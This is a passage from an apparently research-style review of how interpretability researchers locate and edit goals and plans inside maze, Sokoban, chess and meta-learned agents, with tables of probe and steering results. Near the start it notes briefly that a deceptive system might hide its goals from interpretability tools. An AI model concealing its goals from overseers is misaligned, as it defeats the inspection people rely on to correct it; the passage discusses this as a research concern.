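Wentworth takes a more hopeful view of people. His example is Benito, whose job has required him to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set moderation policies and ship books abroad by Christmas. Benito did most of his tasks only once but did them decently. Both observations can be true, because taking on a task is different from acquiring a lasting goal. A system that accepts tasks readily has a search that others can direct for a while, but examples of human versatility don't show whether it also holds its long-term goal in one place. The Sokoban network's goal seems to be spread over many kernels, which suggests that even a very simple goal need not be in one place.

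Wentworth's general defence is that if his assumptions fail, other plans will have problems too. If a system's concepts are unlike ours, most attempts to interpret it will be difficult, and if it has no retargetable search, it may not be very dangerous. The last point holds only if dangerous capabilities require such a search, which he suggests is possible but does not argue for.

### How good the tools would have to be

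Shah's other main objection was that the method fails abruptly when the tools are poor. He compared it with debate, a proposal in which AI systems criticise each other's answers for a human judge. Even a crude tool could help in debate, for instance by letting one system point out that its opponent is thinking about making a pathogen. Retargeting requires knowing exactly where the goal and the search are, so a vague clue doesn't help. Wentworth agreed that the disagreement depends on this objection and the doubt about search.

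The maze experiments qualify this objection a little. Mini and colleagues had found only some of the circuits that track the cheese, yet with a crude edit they could still send the agent to many places. The method degraded gradually in that case, working for some destinations and failing for others. When it failed, the agent headed competently for the corner. That is harmless in a maze, but a powerful system could keep pursuing its old goal in every case except those where researchers happened to test the edit.

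A commenter added that a deceptive system might hide its goals from the tools. The suggested remedy is to apply the tools continuously from the start of training, so that researchers see a goal forming before the system can conceal it. This would be expensive, and it assumes that the tools can recognise a half-formed goal. For the Sokoban network, researchers have used saved copies from training to track how the plan representation and the competition between directions formed. They have not yet done the same for the network's goal, because they would first have to find where the finished network represents it.

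## Do the findings hold in other networks, games and training distributions?

Most of the evidence so far comes from one maze-solver and two separately trained copies of the DRC(3,3). The same researchers also examined other networks, usually in less detail, and other groups have studied agents in different games.

### Maze networks with other cheese regions

Mini and colleagues repeated their regression on maze networks 3 to 15 to see whether the same three features predict which networks reach the cheese and when. The networks are numbered by the size of the region where the cheese was placed during training. The researchers used about 550 mazes for each network and left out networks 1 and 2, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

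| Feature of the maze | Networks with a negative weight | Zero weight | Positive weight | Range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 13 | 0 | 0 | −2.286 to −1.212 |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | 13 | 0 | 0 | −1.606 to −0.276 |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 9 | 3 | 1 | −0.745 to +0.150 |

The first two effects appear in every network. The third, which led to the suggestion that visually close cheese activates the pursuit of cheese, was already doubtful in network 5. In three networks, the regression, which penalises unnecessary weights, dropped this feature.

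The sizes of the regression weights mean little. For network 5, straight-line distance looks about twice as important as the number of steps in the regression on 550 mazes (−0.745 against −0.348), but the two look about equal in the regression on the larger set of mazes. Still, a wider training region did not remove the influence of the corner. Even network 15, which was trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 × 15 squares, is less likely to reach cheese that is far from the corner, though the weights don't show how often it fails.

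This comparison covers only behaviour. Mini and colleagues report cheese-tracking channels and steering only for network 5, so nobody knows whether the other networks store the cheese's location in the same way. Network 15 would be a good one to examine because it had to find cheese across a much larger part of the maze. If training produces a location signal where one is useful, steering should work for more destinations in network 15 than in network 5.

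### Four more copies of the Sokoban network

There is better evidence that the DRC(3,3) reliably learns the same mechanisms, because Taufeeque and colleagues looked inside four more copies trained from different random starting points. They labelled the channels automatically by how well each predicts later moves of the boxes or the agent.

This method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each of the four networks. Of these, 21 to 28 follow boxes and 6 to 8 follow the agent. Three of the networks have five long-term channels, like the original, and the fourth has two. All four have extension kernels that carry a route forward and backward. The winner-takes-all pattern appears in most of the networks according to the paper's text, but in all of them according to a figure caption.

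The channel counts depend on the labelling method. For the original network, the comparison lists 31 box channels and 7 agent channels, while the hand-made labels in the same paper give 20 and 10, plus 29 channels that combine several directions. The kernel patterns are again averages over many kernels.

The path channels and extension kernels are not an accident of one training run. But the five networks share the same architecture, game and training levels, so their similarity can't show which of these the mechanisms depend on.

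### DRCs of other shapes

Bush and colleagues trained two more networks to test whether the arrangement of layers and ticks matters: a DRC(1,9), which runs one layer nine times, and a DRC(9,1), which runs nine layers once. Both perform nine layers of computation per move, like the original. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1), which performs only one.

| Network | Training steps | Unfiltered levels solved | Gain on medium levels from thinking steps |
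|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | 100 million | 84.9% | 0.8 points (five steps) |
| DRC(9,1) | 100 million | 94.2% | 5.3 points (five steps) |
| DRC(1,1) | 2 billion | 89.4% | 5.8 points (six steps) |

The DRC(1,9) gained so little from thinking steps that its behaviour alone would be poor evidence of planning, but its activations are more convincing. Small probes on the activations at individual squares decoded the directions of the agent and the boxes far better than probes on the raw board did, and the decoded plan became more accurate over the 45 ticks of the five thinking steps. Editing the activations along the probes' vectors redirected the agent very reliably in the levels with a short and a long path. These edits redirected boxes less often, but still much more often than random edits did.

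The DRC(9,1) is the more important test because it has no repeated ticks, which makes it close to an ordinary recurrent network. Bush and colleagues could read box directions well only from layers 6 to 8, and agent directions only from layers 8 and 9. The network also needed more moves to form a plan. Edits worked when they were four times as strong as the probe's own weights.

The box probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but editing box directions was much more successful at layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the box plan while only layer 6 changes it. If so, a researcher who edited only the layer with the best probe could see many edits fail and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use its plan.

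The DRC(1,1) plans less far ahead than the DRC(3,3). Its box-direction probe has an F1 score of 72.3% according to the text of the 2024 paper, or 60% according to a figure caption, compared with 84% for the DRC(3,3). The probe predicted the next few box movements well but distant ones less well. During thinking steps, the decoded plan grew longer and more accurate, and the agent became less hasty about pushing its first boxes. The agent also paces in cycles at the start of levels, and thinking steps removed about 60% of these cycles, compared with 75% for the DRC(3,3).

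Six thinking steps raised the DRC(1,1)'s share of hard levels solved only from 7.8% to 9.8%, whereas the DRC(3,3) gained almost seven percentage points. The levels that the DRC(1,1) newly solved with more thinking steps did not have longer solutions, so extra time alone does not seem to make up for its short planning range.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their three main findings about the DRC(3,3) also hold for the DRC(1,1): a causally represented plan, improvement with computation, and pacing. The evidence supports the second and third. For the first, they give only a probe score and report no edits to the DRC(1,1), which shows that the plan can be read from the network but not that the network uses it. Their DRC(1,1) networks also learned unstably and did not match the published learning curve, which may account for part of the weakness.

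### Two ResNets and two conclusions

A residual network, or ResNet, passes the picture through a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. The ResNets in these studies have no memory, so they must choose each move from the current board alone. The two research groups each trained a ResNet on Sokoban, and their accounts differ.

| | ResNet of Bush and colleagues | ResNet of Taufeeque and colleagues |
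|---|---|---|
| Size | 24 blocks | 9 larger blocks, 3.07 million parameters |
| Training steps | 250 million | 2 billion |
| Where probes read the plan | Box directions improve until about layer 10, agent directions until about layer 16 | No single layer scores above 63.9%, but all layers together score 84.5% |
| Edits to the plan | Very successful at the first layer | None reported |
| Conclusion | The network seems to plan iteratively across its layers | The network represents a plan, but the other findings about the DRC don't carry over |

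Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Taufeeque and colleagues say the plan does not improve with more computation, because a network without memory can't use thinking steps and its plan gets no better from one move to the next. But they also found that the plan improves from layer to layer within a single move, a kind of improvement that Bush and colleagues count as iterative planning. Both groups therefore observed a plan developing as the picture passes through the network.

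The 2024 paper claims a "causal plan representation in a ResNet model" in its introduction, but its appendix on that model reports only probes. The best evidence that a ResNet uses its plan comes instead from Bush and colleagues, who edited the plan in their own ResNet and redirected both the agent and the boxes, though they call their results preliminary.

The groups also found the plan in different places. In Bush and colleagues' ResNet, a single layer could hold a fairly complete plan. The box directions decoded from the tenth layer formed a successful plan in two of the four levels they show. In the other ResNet, the combined probe did so much better than any single-layer probe that Taufeeque and colleagues think different layers compute different parts of the plan. Both results could be right, because the two networks differ greatly in depth and training, and the groups calculated their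 F1 scores differently.

Bush and colleagues' edits worked well at the first layer, even though deeper layers gave better readings. A plausible explanation is that an early edit changes the plan while 23 blocks can still build on it. An edit near the end would come too late for the network to extend the new route.

In one example, the plan in the first layer sent two boxes to the same target. Later layers correctly rerouted the lower box to a more distant target, because the upper box could reach only the shared target. In other examples, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets. This resembles what the DRC does, but nobody has examined the ResNet's kernels to see whether the mechanism is the same. In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a ResNet or transformer might learn a different algorithm from the one they found.

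The ResNet results show that a convolutional network without memory can work out a long route in a single pass. The 9-block ResNet's activations predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. The maze-solver is the same kind of network, so its lack of memory is no reason to expect that it doesn't work out a route internally.

Memory seems to help an agent play well. The DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of medium levels and 42.8% of hard ones, while the 9-block ResNet solved 59.4% and 26.2% despite having more than twice as many parameters. Being able to decode a plan easily does not mean the plan is good.

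### Mini PacMan, chess and foraging

Bush and colleagues report evidence that a DRC plans outside Sokoban, in Mini PacMan, a small grid version of the arcade game. But they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The best-known evidence from another game comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. The full program combines this network with a conventional search, but they tested the network alone, so any look-ahead they found had to come from the network.

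The chess study used positions in which the network finds a single best line of play. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Replacing activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice, and some parts of the network carried information from those squares to the squares of earlier moves. This evidence is comparable to the Sokoban evidence because it combines probes and edits, but the look-ahead it tests is much shorter.

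Bush and colleagues point out that the chess study doesn't investigate a wider capacity to plan. A network can look two turns ahead along one line without comparing several lines. The selection of positions also matters, because a network could look ahead when a position has one forcing solution and choose moves without looking ahead in other positions.

Leela's training also differed from the DRC's, because its network learned to match the moves preferred by an explicit search, while the DRC learned only from rewards. Chess is not procedurally generated either. Every ordinary game begins from the same position, and the variety comes from the players' moves. A game with enough possible positions can therefore make memorising answers useless, as procedural generation does.

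*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) introduces ForageWorld, an environment further removed from board games. The agent sees only part of a large world, where it must collect food from patches that run out and avoid predators. The study analyses the behaviour and internal activity of recurrent model-free agents, and reports structured, planning-like behaviour even though they have no explicit world model or dedicated memory module.

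This is an encouraging sign that plans may be found outside small puzzles. But, as with the DRC, planning-like behaviour does not prove that the agent stores a plan. To show that, researchers would need to read the stored route before the agent takes it and change it with a predictable effect.

### How training levels shape what researchers find

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues examined the network of an agent trained on CoinRun, the procedurally generated game in which Langosco and colleagues later demonstrated goal misgeneralization. They found features that responded to objects such as coins, enemies and obstacles. When they edited the network to blind it to one kind of hazard, the agent failed more often because of that hazard.

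"Understanding RL Vision" compared agents trained on different numbers of levels. With more levels, the agents did better on new levels and their features became easier to interpret. Based on this, the paper proposed the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training distribution is diverse enough at that level. An agent trained on only a few levels can recognise each one by some accidental detail, but with thousands it needs something like an obstacle detector.

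The phrase "at a given level of abstraction" matters because CoinRun levels vary in what an agent must avoid but not in where it must go. This fits the failure that Langosco and colleagues saw. An agent could have a clear feature for coins without heading for them, so finding such a feature would not show what the agent pursues.

Goal locations vary more in Sokoban training, where the targets appear in many arrangements and no fixed part of the board could substitute for them. The maze-solver is in between, because its cheese varied in position within a small region. That could explain why it has both a usable cheese signal and an attraction to the corner. However, the diversity hypothesis was based on a correlation, and none of these comparisons separates the variety of goal locations from other differences between the agents.

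Developers can also change which levels the agent trains on most, for instance by aiming for low worst-case regret. This prevents goal misgeneralization better than aiming for a high average reward. Suppose the reward for reaching the cheese is 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 levels. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.999, so training for average reward can improve its score by at most 0.001. But in the one remaining level its regret is 1, the maximum. A method that selects high-regret levels will train the agent on that kind of level far more often.

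*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* supports this reasoning with a proof. Under its assumptions, goal misgeneralization can persist when training gets close to the best average reward, but not when it achieves the lowest possible worst-case regret. In experiments on procedurally generated grid worlds, the methods did not always reach that minimum. They also cannot select a level that separates the cheese from the corner if the generator never produces one.

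Those experiments measured behaviour, so they don't show what changed inside the agents. The better-trained agents may have lost their attraction to the corner, or may have kept it alongside a stronger response to the cheese. Looking for cheese-tracking channels in agents trained by each method could show which happened. The difference would matter if the agents were later placed in levels unlike any the generator had produced.

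### What the successes have in common

The networks in which researchers have found goals or plans differ in memory, depth and game, but they share several convenient features, including activations laid out like the board. Even Leela's network, a transformer, has a set of activations for each square of the chessboard. Researchers can use this layout to choose which activations to examine and edit.

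Bush and colleagues say they assumed this layout. They expect it to hold for some agents that play Atari games from the screen, but not for agents that control simulated robots with fully connected networks, whose activations have no spatial position. A probe for those agents would have to read a whole layer. The researchers also assumed that a linear probe could read the concepts, and say that other agents might require more complex probes.

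The maze, Sokoban and chess agents also see the whole board, so they can lay out any plan on the same map they receive as input. An agent with a partial view must combine what it sees with what it remembers, and may have to plan through places it has never seen. Its plan might include looking around before choosing a route, which a set of arrows on a map could not represent.

These networks are also easier to study because they are small. The maze and Sokoban networks with reported parameter counts have at most about 3.5 million parameters, and the DRC(3,3) is small enough for researchers to inspect every hidden-state channel by eye, which quickly becomes impractical in larger networks.

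The researchers usually knew what to look for because the rules of Sokoban suggest good guesses about what a plan would contain. Small changes to the guess can affect the result. When Bush and colleagues probed for the direction in which the agent leaves a square, instead of the direction from which it arrives, their smallest probes did moderately worse. For Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, they suggest probing for the bricks that the agent plans to remove over the next ten hits. This guess is sensible, but if the probe failed, researchers wouldn't know whether the agent had no plan or planned in other terms.

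These conditions occur together in most of the successful studies, so it is hard to tell which ones the agents need in order to plan and which only make plans easier for researchers to find. Researchers could help separate the two in Sokoban by training one DRC that sees the whole board and another that sees only the squares near the agent, then testing both for a stored route. In a separate experiment, they could keep the full view and replace the convolutional layers with fully connected ones. If the agents still solved levels that require foresight but the usual probes failed, it would be more likely that the probes had missed the agents' plans than that the agents had none.

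## What carries over to larger meta-learned agents

The maze-solver and the Sokoban network each learned a single game, and everything they know about it is in their weights. A meta-learned agent trains on many tasks with different rules, and part of what it learns is how to learn a new task. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it holds what it learns about each new task in memory. It may therefore have learned its goal, or how to reach it, during the current task, in which case studying the weights alone would not reveal what it learned.

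### Learning in memory

Imagine a game with two slot machines and 20 pulls. Each machine has its own chance of paying out, and these chances differ from game to game. A network that trains on many such games can't do well by always preferring the left machine. It has to keep track of which machine has paid and shift towards it, while still trying the other one often enough. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, describe such a network with two functions:

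s_t = g(x_t, s_{t−1})

y_t = f(x_t, s_{t−1})

Here x_t is the latest experience (the last pull and its reward), s_t is the memory, and y_t is the output, such as a probability for each machine. Training shapes f and g, which then stay fixed. Only the memory changes during a game, so if an agent plays better at pull 15 than at pull 2, the improvement must come from changes in its memory. The function g, which updates the memory, therefore works as a learning procedure that nobody wrote by hand. Researchers call this method black-box meta-reinforcement learning.

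### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) used the method to train DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), which acts in a procedurally generated 3D world called XLand 2.0. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and production rules that determine what happens when objects come close together. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube. Some rules are dead ends that destroy objects the agent needs.

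In training, an episode consists of one to six trials at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory until the episode ends and a new task begins. It can therefore use what it discovers in one trial during later trials of the same episode, but not in later episodes.

In one test task, Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA must hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. Combining the right pair of objects creates the cube, combining the wrong pair destroys the ingredients, and AdA can't see either rule. With only one or two trials, it tries combinations and either creates the cube or destroys the ingredients. With more trials, it collects the right objects and combines them more efficiently. Extra trials improved its score on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

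At every step, an encoder compresses the agent's view, the goal, the visible rules, the last action and reward, and timing information into a single vector. A Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its earlier activations, processes these vectors in order. Small networks turn its output into an action and an estimate of future reward.

| | Maze-solver | Sokoban DRC(3,3) | AdA, single-player version |
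|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.5 million | 1.29 million | 353 million |
| Training tasks | 100,000 mazes | 900,000 levels | A pool of 25 billion tasks |
| Training steps | 200 million | 2 billion | 100 billion |
| View | The whole maze from above | The whole board from above | First-person, 72 × 96 pixels |
| Goal | The same in every maze | The same in every level | Varies from task to task |
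| Memory | None | Separate numbers for every square | Stored activations covering about 1,800 past steps |

AdA is about 100 times as large as the maze-solver and 270 times as large as the Sokoban network. A two-player version has 533 million parameters.

AdA's training algorithm includes a model that learns to predict rewards, values and actions four steps ahead, so AdA is not model-free in the strict sense. Since the agent takes 7.5 steps per second, these predictions cover about half a second. Unlike MuZero, AdA doesn't run a tree search over the model's predictions when it acts. If AdA has a plan for finding and combining objects over a 40-second trial, it must have learned to make one, much as the Sokoban network did.

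Bauer and colleagues describe AdA's behavior in its first trials as "structured hypothesis-driven exploration". Their evidence is the agent's paths and rising scores, which show that it learns quickly but not what it stores or how it chooses what to try next.

### What an interpreter would have to look for

AdA receives its goal as six numbers, which specify a relation, whether to negate it, and the shape and colour of two objects. Reading the goal from AdA's activations would therefore be very weak evidence of an internal goal, just as a probe that locates the cheese may only be reading a copy of the input image. The encoder compresses the goal into eight numbers before combining it with the other inputs. An experimenter could easily overwrite those eight numbers, but that would have the same effect as giving the agent a different instruction.

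Even so, AdA comes closer than either puzzle agent to Wentworth's idea of general-purpose search, because it handles many combinations of relations and objects that it never encountered in training. High scores can't show whether a single internal process serves all these goals.

The agent may have to discover the rules, though, and in some environments the goal too. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built *XLand-MiniGrid*, a grid version of XLand that needs much less compute, and hid both the rules and the goal from the agent in their main experiments. In one of their tasks, a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns into a red circle, and the agent is rewarded for placing the red circle next to a green one. Putting the purple square next to a yellow circle ruins the trial. The agent sees only the grid cells around it and learns what counts as success when it receives a reward.

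In a meta-learned agent that has to infer its goal, changing a belief is harder to distinguish from changing a goal. Writing a false cheese location into the maze-solver changes where it goes, but it still pursues cheese. An agent that infers its goal holds a belief about what earns reward, and changing that belief could make it pursue a different kind of outcome, which nobody has managed to do with the maze-solver. The agent would still be seeking reward in a broader sense.

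Finding the right activations would also be harder, because AdA's are not laid out like a board. The encoder turns each moment into one vector, so the memory is organised by time. The location of a black cube might be in the vectors from when the agent saw it, or in a summary the network made later. The cube's direction also changes whenever the agent turns, because the agent sees the world from its own position.

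Exploration also makes behaviour harder to interpret. An agent that walks away from a useful object could be testing a rule, pursuing something else, or lost. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a language-model agent that moves through a small grid. The researchers showed it the whole grid at every step, which removed memory, uncertainty and exploration as competing explanations of its moves. Language-model agents with only a partial view had often backtracked needlessly, and the researchers couldn't easily tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

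Even with the full view, the agent picked up a useless key in 17% of runs in a grid that had no door. The key was a distraction, since the agent knew all the rules. In XLand, picking up an object with no known use can be a good decision, because a hidden rule might require it. Experimenters can therefore judge whether such a pickup is a mistake only if they know what the agent could have known at the time.

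### A comparison with an ideal learner

For very simple tasks, researchers can calculate exactly how an agent should use its experience. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with the correct probabilities of the tasks it might face and updates them after every observation. It chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, accounting for the fact that an action can be worth taking for what it reveals.

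With the two slot machines, this agent needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each. If all payout chances are equally likely beforehand, a machine with three wins and one loss has an expected payout chance of (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%, compared with 50% for an untried machine. The order of wins and losses makes no difference, so an ideal agent would be in the same state after losing first as after losing last.

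Theorists had argued that a fully trained meta-learner should behave like the Bayes-optimal agent and keep track of the same quantities. Mikulik and colleagues tested both claims on ten prediction tasks and four games with two slot machines. The small LSTM networks they trained behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayes-optimal agent. In ten training runs from different random weights, the networks behaved differently early on but converged on nearly the same behaviour.

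To compare the internal states, the researchers asked whether one system could simulate the other. In an exact simulation, a function φ translates each state of the first system into a state of the second. Given the same inputs, both systems must then move through matching states and produce the same outputs. Real networks match only approximately, so the researchers trained a small network to act as φ and measured the error in both the states and the outputs. In the slot-machine games, they first reduced the LSTM's memory from 512 numbers to the same number of dimensions as the ideal agent's state.

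The error in the states was low in almost all tasks, but it was often not significantly lower than for untrained networks. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a reservoir effect, in which a recurrent network with random weights still retains traces of its recent inputs. A flexible enough φ can recover the wins and losses from those traces, even though the network does nothing useful with them.

The test of outputs is more convincing. The researchers translated the ideal agent's state into a memory state, had the trained network compute its output from that memory, and found that the output changed little. This resembles a causal intervention, because the network acts on a memory the researchers constructed. Together with the nearly optimal behaviour, this result is good evidence that these networks track roughly what an ideal learner would.

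The result provides little evidence about planning, though. Pulling an arm changes neither slot machine, so the agent never has to plan around how its actions will change the environment. The method also requires comparing the agent with an ideal solution, which nobody can calculate for XLand. The theory applies only to an agent that has fully optimised its training objective, whereas AdA was still improving after five weeks of training.

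### A transformer that works out routes in its memory

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) examined a meta-learned agent whose tasks do involve routes, a transformer with only three layers. They trained it to imitate optimal actions, using recorded exploration as its experience, whereas AdA learned from reward. At test time it still has to learn each new environment from memory with its weights fixed.

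The network receives a list of memories followed by its current state. Each memory records the state before a move, the action, the state after it and the reward. The states appear as random-looking lists of ten numbers, and new environments use new lists, so the network can't recognise a place from training. It connects the memories with each other and with the current state using attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different items in its input.

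The researchers trained separate networks on an open 5 × 5 grid with a reward on one square and on a branching maze with a reward at one of its ends. The complete maze splits in two at every junction, is seven levels deep and has 127 states. The network often went straight to the reward after the reward had appeared only once in its memories. When the recorded exploration in the grid had reached the reward by a detour, the network took a shortcut in more than 60% of simulations, compared with 2% for chance.

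#### Heading towards the reward in an open grid

In the grid, the network first computes where the states are relative to each other. Early layers mostly connect memories of neighbouring squares, and by the second layer a linear probe can read the agent's position to within about one square. The same layer contains the direction from the agent to the reward, and the network then picks the action that best matches it. For example, if the reward is three squares to the right and one square up, the direction is about 18 degrees above horizontal, so the network should move right.

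This procedure uses a goal without storing a route, much like always stepping to the free square nearest the cheese. It works because the grid has no walls. In Mini and colleagues' mazes, the same rule would often lead the agent into a dead end.

#### Marking the way in a branching maze

The branching maze needs a different procedure. In almost every state, the correct move is back towards the entrance, because the state is on a branch that doesn't lead to the reward. The exceptions are the six states on the path from the entrance to the reward, where the agent should choose a left or right branch. A network that always went back would choose correctly in more than nine out of ten states but never reach the reward.

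Fang and Rajan's account of the network has three steps:

1. While processing its memories, the network links moves backward from the reward towards the entrance and marks those that lie on this path.
2. When it has to act, it checks whether any marked memory involves its current state. If not, it goes back towards the entrance.
3. If there is one, it reads the correct branch from that memory.

Probes can read both the marks and the action that would reverse each recorded move, which is useful because the agent may have recorded only the journey away from the reward. The marks become readable first for memories near the reward and those farthest from it, and only in later layers for those in between. The researchers would expect this order if the network spreads the information step by step.

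#### Testing for a route at decision time

An agent that planned in the usual way when choosing an action would need information about the states between itself and the reward. The researchers tested whether their agent needed this information by blocking attention from the current state to chosen memories, and by allowing attention only to chosen memories.

| Environment | Intervention | Effect on the choice of action |
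|---|---|---|
| Both | Block memories of a state partway along the route | Almost none |
| Grid | Block memories near the agent or the reward in the second layer | The choice gets worse |
| Branching maze | Allow the last layer to use only memories of the current state | Almost none |
| Branching maze | Allow only memories of the current state that lie on the marked path | Almost none |
| Branching maze | Allow only memories of the current state that lie off the marked path | The choice gets worse |

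The researchers also looked for the value of each state, which they defined as γ^d for a state d steps from the reward. In the branching maze, probes could decode this value well for γ = 0.4 but not for γ = 0.8. With γ = 0.4, a state six steps from the reward has a value of 0.004, too small to guide the agent. With γ = 0.8, its value would be 0.26, but the best probe explained only 53% of the variation. In the open grid, probes decoded value better when the researchers measured distance in a straight line rather than in moves, so the probes were probably detecting position.

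Fang and Rajan conclude that the network uses neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. Some earlier studies had suggested, based on behaviour, that meta-learned agents planned with a model. Fang and Rajan allow that other training might produce such planning, but their result shows how easily researchers can misjudge a network's procedure from its behaviour.

The evidence against planning at the moment of decision is fairly good, but the researchers blocked only one state in one layer at a time, so some information could have arrived through another layer. A three-layer network also has little room to follow a long route step by step when it has to act. However, a six-layer version relied on the same kinds of memories in the branching maze, those near the agent and near the reward.

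The conclusion is less secure for the earlier computation. Linking moves backward from the reward resembles the way the Sokoban network extends a route backward from a target. The resulting marks give an action for each state on the way, just as the Sokoban network's arrows do for each square. The marks could count as a stored plan under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, which requires future actions that researchers can predict and change. The remaining test would be to mark a false path in the memories and see whether the network follows it.

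A transformer of this kind processes each memory using only earlier ones, so it can't mark a move recorded before it first found the reward. In the grid, the network did equally well from squares it had seen only before finding the reward and from squares seen only afterwards. Fang and Rajan infer that the network can't depend entirely on marking later memories in the grid. This is consistent with their account, because two positions are enough to work out a direction to the reward when the network chooses a move.

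The detailed analysis covers only the best-performing network for each kind of environment. It is therefore good evidence that a meta-learned network can work this way, but weaker evidence that most would.

### The case for similar plans in larger agents

Varied tasks should make planning more useful. A network can't store a separate solution for each of 25 billion tasks, but a procedure that combines known rules to reach a goal would work for many of them. Bauer and colleagues found that agents scored higher on new tasks after training on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on a pool of 200 million, and the larger of two networks gained more. This supports the claim that training on varied tasks favors general procedures, though these need not involve planning.

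In XLand, as in Sokoban, a short-sighted action can ruin an attempt. Triggering a dead-end rule can use up an object the agent needs and make the rest of the trial worthless. In later trials, once the agent has learned which combinations to avoid, it could benefit from working out the whole sequence before it touches anything. If this pressure led the Sokoban network to store its future moves, it could lead an XLand agent to do the same.

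Another reason for optimism is that separate training runs often produce similar mechanisms or behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in all five of their Sokoban networks, and the ten runs by Mikulik and colleagues converged in behaviour. The backward linking in Fang and Rajan's network suggests that a similar method can arise in a different architecture. But two examples of working backward from a goal are not much to generalise from, since that is an obvious way to find a route when the goal is known.

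### The case against

A large agent may do well by using shortcuts that suit its training tasks. Fang and Rajan's networks illustrate this. Heading straight for the reward works in an open grid and going back by default works in a branching maze, but neither rule would work in the other environment. AdA may have many such rules. It fails a test task in which it must use one object as a tool to move another, a situation that almost never arises in XLand. A planner with a good model of the physics might have found the solution anyway, although the failure could also come from poor control or a poor understanding of the objects.

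Training on varied tasks could also produce several procedures in the same network. AdA has to explore, remember what it discovered, navigate, and carry out a known solution. It also receives the number of trials remaining, so it can explore early and collect reward later. An edit that redirects the agent in its fifth trial might have no effect in the first, and researchers who studied only one phase could mistake the procedure used there for the agent's general method.

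Goal information in AdA is probably even more spread out than in the maze-solver. The encoder adds the goal to the vector for every step, and the transformer stores activations from 300 earlier steps in each layer. If an experimenter changed the goal only from the current step onwards, the activations from hundreds of earlier steps would still contain information about the old goal. The network might ignore this information or treat the change as an error.

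Differences in architecture may also limit what carries over. Bauer and colleagues found that a recurrent network without attention could not adapt in XLand, while adding attention recovered most of the Transformer-XL's performance. An agent that succeeds there can use attention to access distant timesteps directly, so it doesn't need to pass a signal from square to square as the Sokoban network's kernels do. Even if it plans, researchers may find nothing that resembles a path channel.

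Research on language models shows that a probe can detect information that a large network may not use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked models from three families to complete rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the end of the first line. But when the researchers replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match, in 63% of samples at the best layer. The other models kept relying on the word they had to rhyme with. Luo, Aghzal and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied language-model agents that navigate a grid. In 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model, a probe identified the best move but the agent chose a worse one. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect, but edits based on how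 activations naturally change with value improved the agents' choices. The agents could therefore be made to use the information, but a probe alone would have given a misleading picture of how they decide.

### Testing the parts separately

The evidence so far suggests that the methods of the small-agent studies carry over better than their specific findings. Researchers can still use probes, edits and comparisons with untrained networks, but an agent like AdA lacks most of the conditions that made the small agents easy to examine. A useful next step would be to study an agent that has to learn from memory but is small enough to analyze in detail.

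XLand-MiniGrid would suit this purpose because it is open-source, runs quickly, and lets experimenters choose whether to show the agent its goal and rules. They could train a small agent with the goal hidden and run two episodes with the same rules but different goals. Once the agent had learned both tasks, they would insert its memory from the second episode into the first and start a new trial.

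Nikulin and colleagues' environment places the objects at random at the start of every trial, so remembering a location or a fixed string of moves would not help. If the agent then pursued the second goal in the new layout, its memory would contain something closer to a goal than the maze-solver's cheese channels do. Replacing the entire memory would in effect give the agent a different past, so the experimenters would next have to find the smallest part that changes the goal when replaced. If replacing a small part changed the goal while the agent kept using the rules it had discovered, its memory would store the goal and the rules separately.

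A simpler version would work on AdA itself, for anyone with access to it. In training, AdA's goal stays the same throughout an episode. An experimenter could let it discover the hidden rules over several trials, then give it a new goal that depends on the same rules, and compare it with a copy that starts the new goal with an empty memory. If the experienced agent did much better, that would show it can apply what it learned to a goal it didn't have while learning. If it kept gathering objects for the old goal, what it remembers would be closer to a habit than to knowledge of the rules.
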